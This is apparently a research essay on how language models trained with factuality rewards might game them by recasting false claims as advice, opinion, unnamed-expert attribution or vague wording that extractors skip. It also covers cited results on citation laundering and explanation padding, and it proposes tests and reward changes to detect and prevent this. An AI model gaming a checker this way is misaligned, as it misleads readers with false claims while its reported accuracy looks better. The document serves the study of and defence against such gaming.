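The first step is to collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after training, with the same sampling settings. The next is to recover the factual claim implied by each sentence framed as opinion or as something unverifiable, so that "I'd take vitamin C daily to stay clear of colds" becomes "Taking vitamin C every day prevents colds". A complaint about the taste of the tablets contains no such claim. Extractors usually keep "Many doctors say…" as a claim about doctors, so this step has to cover extracted claims about what people say as well as sentences the extractor skipped. The recovered claims then go through the same check as the directly stated ones.

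The recast share is the share of an answer's factual content that appears only inside frames. If the answer also states a framed claim outright, the claim counts as stated.

Suppose an answer states 10 claims as fact before training, 7 of them true, and frames 2 more as opinion or unverifiable statements, 1 of them true. After training, it states 7 claims as fact, all true, and frames 5, of which only 1 is true. The three false claims once stated as fact are now framed. The table compares this answer with one where the model deleted those three claims and one where it had learned the facts and corrected them.

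| Answer | Stated (true) | Framed (true) | Reported precision | Precision over all claims | Recast share | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 (7) | 2 (1) | 70% | 67% | 17% | 4 |
| After recasting | 7 (7) | 5 (1) | 100% | 67% | 42% | 4 |
| After deletion | 7 (7) | 2 (1) | 100% | 89% | 22% | 1 |
| After real learning | 10 (10) | 2 (1) | 100% | 92% | 17% | 1 |

After rephrasing, reported precision rises from 70% to 100% in all three cases, but precision over all 12 claims stays at 67% because the reader still gets the same four false claims.

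No single column is enough to measure the shift. Deleting claims raises the recast share from 17% to 22% even when the model recasts nothing, because the total shrinks, so the number of framed claims matters as well as their share. Padding the original answer with 12 safe, true claims would have raised precision over all claims from 67% to 83% with all four false claims still in place.

The accuracy of the framed claims also helps detect the shift. In the recasting case, it falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 5, while the accuracy of the stated claims rises to 100%. A model that had only become chattier would probably have reframed true and false claims alike. If it had reframed three of the ten stated claims at random, about two of them would have been true, and reported precision would have stayed near 70%.

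One answer proves little, so the comparison needs hundreds of prompts. It also needs a measure of chance variation, since a model rarely writes the same answer twice. Sampling the untrained model twice on each prompt shows how often a claim stated as fact in one answer appears as an opinion or unverifiable statement in the other. Researchers could then match claims by meaning across the untrained and trained models and count how many false claims that the untrained model stated as fact are reworded in either way by the trained model.

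### Claims per sentence

Dividing the number of claims the extractor finds by the number of sentences gives a signal that takes less work to compute, since it requires no unwrapping. Recasting claims as advice or opinion lowers this ratio because the sentences stay in the answer but the extractor no longer counts their claims. If each claim in the example has its own sentence, the ratio starts at 10/12, or 0.83, and recasting lowers it to 7/12, or 0.58. Deletion removes the sentences too, which gives 7/9, or 0.78, while real learning leaves the ratio at 0.83.

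Song and colleagues measured this ratio for GPT-4's answers to 200 prompts from each of several sources, to check that their extractor picked out verifiable content.

| Type of prompt | Checkable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.03 |
| Chats that users shared on ShareGPT | 0.92 |
| Simple explanations (Reddit) | 1.71 |
| History questions (Reddit) | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
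| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |

The stories averaged 34 sentences, so the extractor found about one claim per story.

These differences are much larger than anything recasting is likely to cause, so the mix of prompts must stay fixed between tests. A test set that is half biographies and half ShareGPT chats would have an average ratio of 1.50. If a later test used 30% biographies and 70% chats, the average would drop to about 1.27 even if the model hadn't changed.

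With the prompts and the extractor held fixed, a drop in the number of extracted claims per sentence is a reason to check opinions and vague statements for recast factual claims. It doesn't prove recasting, because a friendly opening line or a closing question also lowers the ratio. The ratio can also miss recasting. The extractor usually still counts a "Many doctors say" sentence as a claim, and a model that packs more facts into its other sentences can keep the average steady.

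### Paired tests of the reward

A before-and-after count shows that the wording changed but not whether the reward favoured the change. To test that, a researcher can take one answer, change only how one claim is framed, score both versions and record the difference.

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for the rewards used to train search agents, which are models that look up documents and cite them. One edit, which they call citation laundering, replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent never retrieved and left the question, searches and answer unchanged. The paired margin is the edited version's reward minus the original's, and an attack succeeds if the margin is zero or more.

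Under the original reward, the edit succeeded in 4.30% of cases when a word-overlap rule chose the replacement passage, and in 6.66% when the replacement was whichever of up to eight candidates earned the most reward. The average margin in the second test was −0.489, so the edit usually lowered the reward substantially. Reporting only that average would hide the cases in which the edit raised the reward.

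Liu and colleagues are also careful about results of zero. If an event never occurs in n independent questions, the 95% upper bound on its rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 593 questions, the bound is 0.50%. The count includes only pairs in which the edit triggers the intended violation and no other, because a reward might reject an edited answer for an unrelated fault.

A framing test could use seven versions of each answer: the bare claim, the four frames, an honest hedge and a version without the claim. The last version is needed because recasting a claim earns more than deleting it only if the quality judge rates the answer higher with the recast sentence than without it. The set should include both true and false claims, to show whether framing raises the reward in general or only for claims that would fail the check. For each version, the researcher would record whether the extractor found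 the claim, the verifier's verdict and how the judge rated the answer, because the total reward alone wouldn't show which of the three components caused a change.

Another useful test is to compare the effect of a frame with that of a correction. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, did this for automatic scores that rate whether a summary agrees with its source document. They built two phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", from word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. Adding these to the end of a summary raised the scores of most specialised metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as human corrections of real errors did. In one example, which they say they picked for effect, the score of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

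The empty phrases hardly affected GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model. This is mildly encouraging for checkers built on language models, but empty phrases are easier to handle than frames. A verifier loses nothing by ignoring "the document discusses", but an extractor's instructions tell it to skip "I'd take vitamin C daily", so any factual claim that sentence implies goes unchecked.

In the ten-claim answer about colds, recasting one false claim as advice raises the precision term from 0.727 to 0.800, while correcting the claim would raise it to 0.818. Recasting the claim therefore earns 80% of the increase that correcting it would, before the judge's assessment is counted.

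### Testing the judge

Measuring the judge's preference needs more care, because a language model that rewrites a sentence tends to change other things too, and the judge may be responding to better grammar or rhythm. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by rewriting twice. A model first rewrites an answer to add a feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The judge compares the two rewritten versions, so both reflect the rewriter's style. To test framing, the judge would compare "I'd take vitamin C daily to stay clear of colds" with the bare claim that the same model produced by removing the opinion framing from that sentence.

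Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness among other features, so their results bear on whether a judge would cancel the gain from recasting claims. They used 100 questions about language-processing research and compared specific answers with vaguer ones that made many broad statements. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on more than half of the pairs, and they chose the vague answer far more often than people did. Language models acting as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties in the training data because they are harder to prove false.

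Judges that penalize "I'm not sure" may still reward "can support your resilience". The evidence is indirect, since the vague answers were vague throughout and also covered more topics. All four reward models were also trained on the same preference data. Still, the evidence suggests that results on expressions of doubt don't reliably predict results on the other frames.

Averages can also hide a judge's mistakes. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change in either direction when only the wording changes. When hedges were added to GPT-4's wrong answers, Llama-3-70B's accuracy rose by 8.3 points, but 13.5% of its verdicts changed, some for the worse. The researchers also ran each comparison of two answers in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

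### From paired tests to predictions about training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested whether measurements of a reward can predict what training will do. The test needed a task with a known true score, so it used access rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. The model had to explain each decision by naming the features behind it, and a program can work out exactly which features mattered.

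They then built faulty scorers and took two measurements of each before any training. The reward gap is the average difference between the faulty score and the true one, and its sign shows whether the scorer tends to score too high. Selection error is the probability that the scorer gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counted as half. A scorer that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. Another, which checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize naming extra ones, had a selection error of 0.208.

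Training against this second scorer led the model to pad its explanations by naming more and more features. By the end, the scorer gave them 0.940 on average, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs with the exact score as the reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

The judge's selection error mattered more than how much it inflated scores. A language-model judge gave the starting model 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly, with a selection error of 0.090. The model trained on this judge's scores did about as well as those trained on the exact score.

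We can work out the selection error for recasting without running an experiment. Suppose two answers are identical except that one deletes a false claim and the other successfully recasts it as advice. The deletion is better for the reader, but the two answers tie on the claim-checking score, which gives that score a selection error of 0.5 on such pairs. A test set without recast claims would not reveal this error.

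These measurements can fail to predict the size of the effect with other software and models. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment with different ones, the damage was in the same direction but smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs, compared with 0.218 originally.

A model may also never learn a behaviour that its reward favours. Liu and colleagues trained a model with the original reward, which sometimes favoured laundered citations, and found no laundered citations in 3,840 of its answers. A paired test can show whether recasting a claim would increase the reward, but checking whether a trained model actually recasts claims requires new answers from that model.

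### Asking readers what they believe

A count of sentences framed as opinion or as unverifiable will include honest hedges, which lower the reader's confidence to match the writer's uncertainty. Wording alone doesn't distinguish these from recast claims because, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes, speakers hedge out of politeness and to limit their accountability, as well as to express doubt. The alternative to counting is to ask readers.

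*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines good expressions of confidence by their effect on a reader rather than by the words the model used. The reader sees a long answer, then gets a related question and assigns a probability to each possible reply. The text is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the replies that readers believe with 70% confidence are correct.

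For vitamin C, different groups of people would read the bare claim, a framed version, an honest hedge or an answer that leaves the claim out. Everyone would then estimate the probability that daily vitamin C prevents colds in most people. The share of the bare claim's effect that survives the frame is

retained effect = (framed − omitted) / (bare − omitted)

If the bare claim raises a reader's belief from 40% to 80%, an "I feel" version that raises it to 70% retains 75% of the effect, and a hedge that raises it only to 45% retains 12.5%. A cutoff of 50% seems reasonable, as long as researchers set it before seeing the results.

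Retained effect measures whether readers still come away believing the claim, and calibration measures whether their confidence matches how often such claims are true. In the worked example, only one of the five framed claims after training was true. If readers believed those five with 70% confidence on average, they would be overconfident by 50 percentage points. If their average confidence were 20%, the frames would be accurate hedges, and the rise in the recast share would be an improvement.

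Band and colleagues score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. Vitamin C doesn't prevent colds in most people, so a reader who is 70% confident that it does has given the correct answer only 30% and scores ln(0.30), or −1.20. A reader who is 45% confident scores ln(0.55), or −0.60. Over many claims, readers get the best expected score when their probabilities match the real ones, so a model can't improve the score by making them doubt everything.

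There is some evidence that real hedges have large effects. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read messages from a worker who had been told where to place a puzzle piece, and judged whether the piece was in the right place. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the messages were generic and 36.4% when they were hedged, not far from the 30.1% accepted by people who could see the board. Hedged messages also made them better at telling right moves from wrong ones. When hedges depended on a threshold of measured uncertainty, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and didn't show the same improvement, so hedges apparently have to appear in the right places to be useful.

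It is safer to ask readers how probable a specific claim is than to ask only whether a chatbot's answer seems credible. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared plain scientific conclusions with versions that used words such as "might" or "the study suggests". The hedges made people see the conclusions as less general (a regression coefficient of −0.30) but only slightly less credible (−0.14). A survey that asked only about credibility could therefore miss a change in what people thought the chatbot claimed.

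### Sources of error

**Unwrapping can invent claims.** A language model told to find a fact inside "Bring a list of your medicines" might produce "Patients who bring a list recover faster", which the advice doesn't suggest. The entailment rule guards against this in ordinary extraction, and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* reports that 99% of the claims extracted by its tool, Claimify, satisfy it. But the rule is too strict for unwrapping. "I'd take vitamin C daily to stay clear of colds" implies that vitamin C prevents colds but doesn't entail it, because the sentence could accurately report what someone would do even though vitamin C doesn't work. A better test is to show people the sentence and the recovered claim, and ask whether the sentence gave them that idea.

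Researchers can also measure the error rate of unwrapping directly. They can run it on pure matters of taste, where any recovered claim is an invention, and on framed sentences they made from known claims, to see how many of those claims it recovers. Even a small error rate matters if training changes the style of the answers. Suppose unwrapping invents a claim in 5% of genuine opinions and ordinary advice. If training raises the number of such sentences from 10 to 30 per answer, invented claims rise from 0.5 to 1.5 per answer. That increase of one claim is a third of the three-claim shift in the worked example.

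**Different extractors produce different claims.** Song and colleagues compared 300 pairs of outputs from GPT-4 and their own open-weight extractor, and only 43.7% matched exactly. Most differences were probably small, since the average word-overlap score was 0.801 out of 1. But extractors can also divide a sentence differently, which changes the counts. If the extractor splits a stated sentence into five claims while unwrapping returns a framed sentence as a single claim, the recast share will be too low. The simplest solution is to unwrap the framed sentence first, then run the result through the same extractor as everything else. Repeating the analysis with a second extractor would show whether the conclusion depends on which extractor is used.

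**Evidence is often missing**, which may be the biggest problem. About 42% of the hand-labelled VeriScore claims were inconclusive. Precision would be 55% if all of these were false and about 97% if all were true. That range is nearly twice as wide as the difference between recasting (67%) and deletion (89%) in the example.

Collecting more search results probably wouldn't help much. Annotators found the first result informative for 35.6% of claims and the tenth for only 13.3%. It would be better to choose questions on which good evidence exists, such as those covered by systematic reviews, and to have people read the full documents for a sample of claims. The results should list supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims separately, for both stated and framed claims. A rise in framed claims that the evidence contradicts would be much more worrying than a rise in inconclusive ones.

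### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment would train copies of one model on the same prompts with four different rewards:

- the quality judge alone
- the precision term alone
- the two-part reward, with a checker that skips advice and opinion
- the same two-part reward, with a checker that unwraps framed sentences and checks them too

The last two runs differ only in whether the checker covers framed claims, so if the amount of recasting differs too, that would be strong evidence that the gap in coverage causes the difference. The judge-only run shows how much advice and opinion the judge encourages by itself.

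A separate checker would measure the results. It should extract the factual claims from sentences that frame them as opinion or as unverifiable, and it should use different language models and evidence from those in training. Its scores should not be used to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because the researchers might then select a model that scores well only through the checker's mistakes. Human fact-checkers would review a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Arunkumar and colleagues recorded the true score of every answer during training, which let them see when it diverged from the reward. Extracting the claims from every answer would take a lot of resources, but checking a few hundred answers at regular intervals would also show when the scores diverge.

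The main explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Under the ordinary two-part reward | In the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting to avoid the check | False claims move into frames, and readers still believe them | Little or no shift when the checker unwraps |
| The judge likes advice and opinion | True and false claims both move into frames | A similar shift with the judge alone |
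| Deletion | False claims disappear and the total falls | At least as much deletion with the precision term alone |
| Padding | True claims increase while the number of false ones stays the same | More padding with the precision term alone |
| Real learning | Precision over all claims rises and the total holds steady | A similar gain when the checker unwraps |
| Honest hedging | Framed claims increase, but readers' confidence matches their accuracy | The reader test separates this from recasting in every run |

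Several of these could happen at once, so it is useful to measure how much of the rise in reported precision each one explains. In the worked example, reported precision rose by 30 points, but precision over all claims didn't rise.

The prompts should include health, travel and money questions, where advice is natural, as well as biographies, where it isn't. If recasting claims depends on whether advice fits the question, it should be more common in the first group. Each reward also needs several runs with different random seeds. Liu and colleagues had one run per reward and acknowledge that they couldn't measure variation between runs.

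One uninteresting cause of a negative result could be that the model rarely produces framed claims to begin with. In the *HERALD* training run with an added penalty for laundered citations, only 18 of 58,368 answers triggered the penalty, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Half of the runs could therefore start from a model already trained on equal numbers of true and false framed claims. If recasting of false claims increases only in those runs, the reward can strengthen the behaviour but doesn't easily create it.

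The other possible cause is a weak model. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave one small model more preparatory training, the damage from the faulty scorer rose from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087, with nothing else changed. Recasting benefits a model only when a claim is doubtful, so researchers should confirm beforehand that the model can tell its true claims from its false ones better than chance. If it can, and none of 300 independent test prompts produces a false claim recast as opinion or as something unverifiable, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such answers is about 1%.

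## Changing the reward so that rephrasing does not pay

Recasting the false claim in the ten-claim answer about colds raises precision from 0.80 to 0.89, because extraction no longer finds it. A developer could remove that gain by checking more of the answer, changing what earns reward, or training on examples that omit doubtful claims. Researchers have tried versions of all three, mostly to reduce false claims or overly short answers. They did not measure recasting, so their results are better evidence of each remedy's drawbacks than of whether it would work here.

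### Unwrapping claims before checking them

The most direct remedy is to have the extractor pull the factual claim out of each rephrased sentence before the search. The vitamin C advice would then count as an unsupported claim again, and precision would return to 0.80.

Chen, Asai and colleagues wrote extraction instructions that do part of this. When a sentence contains "may be", "might be" or "could be", the extractor should extract "the factual association, typical usage, or commonly reported function" if documentation, community consensus or reputable user reports support it. They used these instructions for the VeriScore reward they compared with Binary RAR, and for evaluating long answers from all their models.

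Given "Vitamin C might prevent colds", an extractor could follow this instruction and write the bare claim, "Vitamin C prevents colds". It could also write "People commonly take vitamin C to prevent colds", which is a true statement about how people use vitamin C. Unwrapping would then have turned the hedge into something like an attribution, and the verifier would probably accept it.

Under these instructions, the extractor would still miss most of the four vitamin C sentences. It would skip "I'd take" as advice and "I feel" as opinion. It also has to copy claims exactly as stated and keep the source of any quotation, so "Many doctors say" stays a claim about doctors. "Can support your resilience" is closer to the hedged phrases, but the extractor should list only claims that someone could look up, and it's unclear what they would look up for this one.

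A fuller version of the extractor would extract the factual claim however it is phrased and skip only matters of taste. If an answer attributes a claim about vitamin C to doctors, the extractor would list both the claim that doctors say this and the claim about vitamin C, unless the answer itself rejects the vitamin C claim. Nobody appears to have published a training run with an extractor like this.

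### Checking the whole answer at once

Binary RAR avoids the extraction problem by giving the verifier the entire answer. The verifier is instructed to count wrong cause-and-effect relationships as errors, and "to stay clear of colds" implies one. The table shows the results when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with three different rewards. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares chat answers. The ten general tests also cover knowledge, reasoning and coding.

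| Reward | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| Quality judge alone | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

The VeriScore reward made long answers much more accurate but lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. In the published examples, the model trained on it drifted towards high-level, trivially true statements. Many of those can be checked, so this is closer to partial omission than to recasting. Still, the pressure towards less specific wording remained even though the extractor also picks out claims hedged with "may be". Every run in the comparison included the hedging instruction, so we can't tell what that instruction contributed.

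Binary RAR did better on accuracy and kept general skills almost intact. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the general average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The gains on short questions came largely from declining to answer. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it did about as well as before training, so it hadn't lost knowledge.

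In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This suggests that the model selectively deleted incorrect claims. The extractor in this evaluation skips advice and opinion, so it would also have missed any claims rephrased as either. But biographies leave little room for advice, so deletion is the more likely explanation.

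Tests of other versions of the reward suggest that it must both judge the whole answer and score it as pass or fail. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail with a 50% threshold still hurt chat quality. When the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model learned the styles the verifier favoured. When the reward counted only contradicted claims as errors, the model produced true but less relevant statements.

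Of the four vitamin C sentences, Binary RAR would probably stop the advice and the opinion but not the vague one. It would stop "Many doctors say" only if the verifier checks the claim attributed to the doctors.

### Paying for required content

Under a strict reward, a model is safer saying less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much content a model drops as a result. They trained two small open models with a reward of 1 if every factual sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. To counter the loss of content, they added a rubric for each question, a checklist of the information a good answer should contain. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a checklist, and another model merged the two into at most 25 points, some required and some optional.

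Coverage of the required points earns up to 0.8. The last 0.2, for optional points, is available only once the answer covers every required one. The version with the best balance was

reward = 0.5·G + 0.4·C + 0.1·W

where G is the strict all-supported score, C is coverage, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
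|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Strict support alone | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage alone | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and judge | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Strict support alone | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Coverage alone | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Support, coverage and judge | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

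The strict reward cut the number of factual sentences in the DeepSeek model's answers by more than half. In early runs, the model's answers shrank within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to penalize very short ones. The strict reward also hurt creative writing, where facts hardly matter. Qwen's win rate there fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, but it rose to 29.2% under the combined reward.

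Rewarding coverage solves the problem of thin answers, but it could make rephrasing factual claims more attractive. The judge that labels each sentence has a category for sentences that need no factual attribution, and it could easily put advice in it. The checklist also specifies only what the answer should cover, not how it should be worded.

Suppose a checklist has five required points and no optional ones, and one point is whether vitamin C prevents colds. Covering that point adds 0.4 × 0.8/5, or 0.064, to the reward. Suppose also that everything else in the answer has support and the model is 50% sure of the claim. Beyond the reward that all versions of the answer share, stating the claim adds an expected 0.25 + 0.064, or 0.314. Deleting it adds 0.5, and recasting it adds 0.564 if the judge exempts the sentence from checking and also marks the point as covered. Deletion and recasting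 tie under precision alone, but here recasting scores higher even without the judge's 0.1.

The developer can close this gap by adding the finding to the checklist as "says that daily vitamin C doesn't prevent colds in most people". False advice then doesn't earn the point, however the model words it. Li and colleagues use a similar checklist of verified facts that the untrained model could already express. But the model can still present a false claim about anything missing from the checklist as opinion or as unverifiable without losing reward.

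### Limiting which content can earn reward

Attribution needs separate treatment because it can earn a higher reward than deletion. The closest evidence comes from web publishing. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulates repeated rounds between publishers that rewrite their pages so that AI search engines will cite them and a platform that adapts its defences.

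Their platform gives each page a suspicion score based on known manipulation patterns. It then lowers the score, up to a cap, for every factual detail in the new version that the old version supports, and ranks pages with lower scores higher. In their example, a page about earbuds lowers its score by stating the battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight of each bud, while phrases like "expert-recommended" and "industry-leading" raise it.

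Xu and colleagues then scored the same rewrites under five definitions of creditable content. The factual details were mostly verifiable, but most of the attributions and signs of authority were not, so rewarding these would encourage invented sources. In another test, the simulated publisher created a "support page" that backed up its fabricated claims, and checking against that page missed a substantial share of them. A search for what many doctors say has the same weakness if it returns pages from supplement sellers.

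A two-part reward could apply this principle by giving no credit for statements about what unnamed people say. If the checker drops the "Many doctors say" sentence from both the supported count and the total, precision is 8/9, or 0.89, the same as if the claim had been deleted. The attribution no longer earns extra credit, but it still keeps the claim from being checked. If the checker instead keeps the sentence in the total without counting it as supported, precision is 8/10, and the attribution gains nothing. Extending the rule to named sources would penalize "Linus Pauling argued that vitamin C prevents colds", which belongs in any history of the subject. Advice and opinion are unaffected because they never earned claim-checking credit.

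The simulation also suggests that credit and penalties work best together. With the credit but no suspicion penalty, publishers exploited the credit, and the combined score for users and publishers turned negative. With the penalty alone, the score stayed near zero. Even when the simulated publisher knew the rule, the full scheme scored well above the penalty alone, because the best way to game it was to add checkable facts. However, the simulation models publishers rewriting pages, not models in training. The platform also tests a page against its earlier version, so an old falsehood can earn credit.

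### Training a model to commit only to what it is sure of

Luo and colleagues use no reward in the first stage of their method. GPT-5 first removes or weakens whatever depends on unreliable reasoning steps. The model then learns by imitation to label its own steps as reliable or unreliable and to write the more careful answer. In the second stage, a larger model trained this way guides a smaller one, word by word, on the smaller model's own answers.

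Imitation gives a lucky evasion no extra weight, and the cutoff for stating a claim stays fixed. If a correct claim is worth u₁ and a wrong one costs u₂, stating it pays when

p ≥ u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

The break-even point is 0.5 when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct claim, and 0.67 when the penalty is twice as large. Under a precision reward, the break-even point instead rises as the model improves. In tests on two models, cutoffs of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best results.

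The next table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of questions.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Imitation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Imitation and guidance | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, imitation reached an F1@K of 71.8, against about 68 for either reward and 61.5 with no training.

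The comparison with Binary RAR is weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies stayed at about 30% after training with Binary RAR. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same model, the share of unsupported claims in biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, so precision more than doubled. Different checkers could explain different precision levels, but they hardly explain why only one run improved. Luo and colleagues' retrained version probably doesn't show the reward at its best.

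GPT-5's instructions leave room for recasting because they allow it to "downweight, soften, or omit" unreliable content. Omission is harmless, but softening could turn "prevents colds" into "can support your resilience", and the model being trained would learn to copy it. The trained Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter, so they probably handled unreliable content mostly by omitting it. However, all the precision figures come from VeriScore, which would miss any softened claims it doesn't extract.

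This weakness is fairly easy to fix. A developer could take "soften" out of the instructions, or remove the opinion phrasing from the roughly 5,000 rewritten answers and inspect them before training starts. One inspection is enough because the set of examples is fixed, whereas a reward has to work on every new answer the model produces.

### Two blunter rules

A developer could also count every unverifiable statement as an error. Precision would then return to 0.80 whether the vitamin C claim was rephrased as advice, as opinion or in vague terms. The "many doctors say" version could still pass, because a search may confirm it. But if the answer also contains three sensible pieces of advice, such as resting or seeing a doctor about a lasting fever, precision falls to 8/13, or 0.62, and the model learns to stop giving advice to people who asked for it.

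Penalizing listed hedging phrases, as *ClaimDiff-RL* does for image captions, takes even less compute, but a list of doubt words would miss all four vitamin C sentences. If the developer adds "I feel" and "many doctors say", the model can switch to "my own pick would be" or "doctors often tell patients". Xu and colleagues tested a filter for 24 promotional phrases, and it changed the visibility of rewritten pages by 1% or less with their main search engine. A list of doubt words also penalizes "I doubt that it works" but not "I'd take vitamin C daily", which is more misleading.

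### The remedies compared

The table applies each remedy to the vitamin C claim. The last column shows how each remedy would affect the honest hedge, "Some people take vitamin C to prevent colds, but I doubt that it works for most of them." The entries are predictions from the instructions and formulas, since nobody has run the test.

| Remedy | Advice | Personal opinion | Unnamed experts | Vagueness | Honest hedge |
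|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwrapping only "may be" and similar | Escapes | Escapes | Passes as a claim about doctors | Unclear | Skipped, though "might" counts as a bare claim |
| Unwrapping every frame | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if the content is a separate claim | Stopped only if the extractor settles on one meaning | Safe if the extractor keeps the doubt |
| Whole-answer check (Binary RAR) | Probably stopped | Probably stopped | Depends on the verifier | Escapes | Safe |
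| Coverage of required points | Escapes, may earn extra | Escapes, may earn extra | May earn extra | May earn extra | May earn extra |
| No credit for attributions | Escapes | Escapes | Loses its bonus, or stopped if it stays in the total | No change | No change |
| Imitating careful answers | Mostly omitted | Mostly omitted | Mostly omitted | May survive as softened text | Possible, if the examples include it |
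| Unverifiable counts as an error | Stopped | Stopped | May pass | Stopped | Penalized |
| Penalty for listed phrases | Escapes | Escapes unless listed | Escapes unless listed | Escapes | Penalized if listed |

Checking the claim inside every framed statement handles the most kinds of rephrasing, and adding a checklist of the findings would also deal with thin answers. Vagueness is the hardest to stop, because any rule strict enough to catch it also catches a lot of harmless text.

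### How strict should the reward be?

Even full unwrapping has a drawback. If the extractor reduces "might prevent colds" and "prevents colds" to the same claim, a model that is 40% sure gains nothing from saying "might". It will either assert the claim or drop it, and the reader won't learn that the model is unsure. The extractor could record how strongly the sentence asserts the claim and score that strength against the evidence, much as Band and colleagues score readers' forecasts. That would be fairer, but it adds another judgement that a language model can get wrong.

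Unwrapping can also cause good advice to be marked as an unsupported claim. VeriScore would do this if the extractor recovered a claim from "Bring a list of your medicines" and the search returned nothing decisive. A gentler rule would penalize an unwrapped claim only when the evidence contradicts it, and keep the usual rule for bare claims. The advice about medicines would then not count against the answer, but the vitamin C advice still would, because the trials contradict it.

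But the gentler rule lets obscure inventions through, so the model would have a reason to use frames exactly where evidence is thin.

Supporters of a strict rule can point out that people ask for advice about health and money, and then act on it. "I'd take" doesn't warn them that the claim is doubtful, and if advice is exempt from checking, a model can learn in training to phrase doubtful claims as advice. Basing the reward on a claim's content, whatever its label, prevents this. The Supreme Court took the same approach to "In my opinion John Jones is a liar".

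The argument for tolerating some rephrasing is that its harm is still hypothetical, while the harm from strictness has been measured. Rewards that strictly required support made answers shorter and less complete. In the publishing simulation, removing suspicious pages left publishers on the shopping benchmark with about half their exposure before any rewriting, while the milder scheme left exposure almost unchanged. Some framed claims are also true, and some framings do lower a reader's confidence.

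For a general chatbot, the gentler rule seems the better starting point, provided the developer uses a separate checker to track the share of claims recast as opinion or unverifiable statements, and tightens the rule if false claims start to accumulate among them. For a medical chatbot, the developer could justify the strict rule from the start. Systematic reviews cover many of the claims it would make, so fewer true claims would fail for lack of evidence, and following bad advice could do readers more harm.
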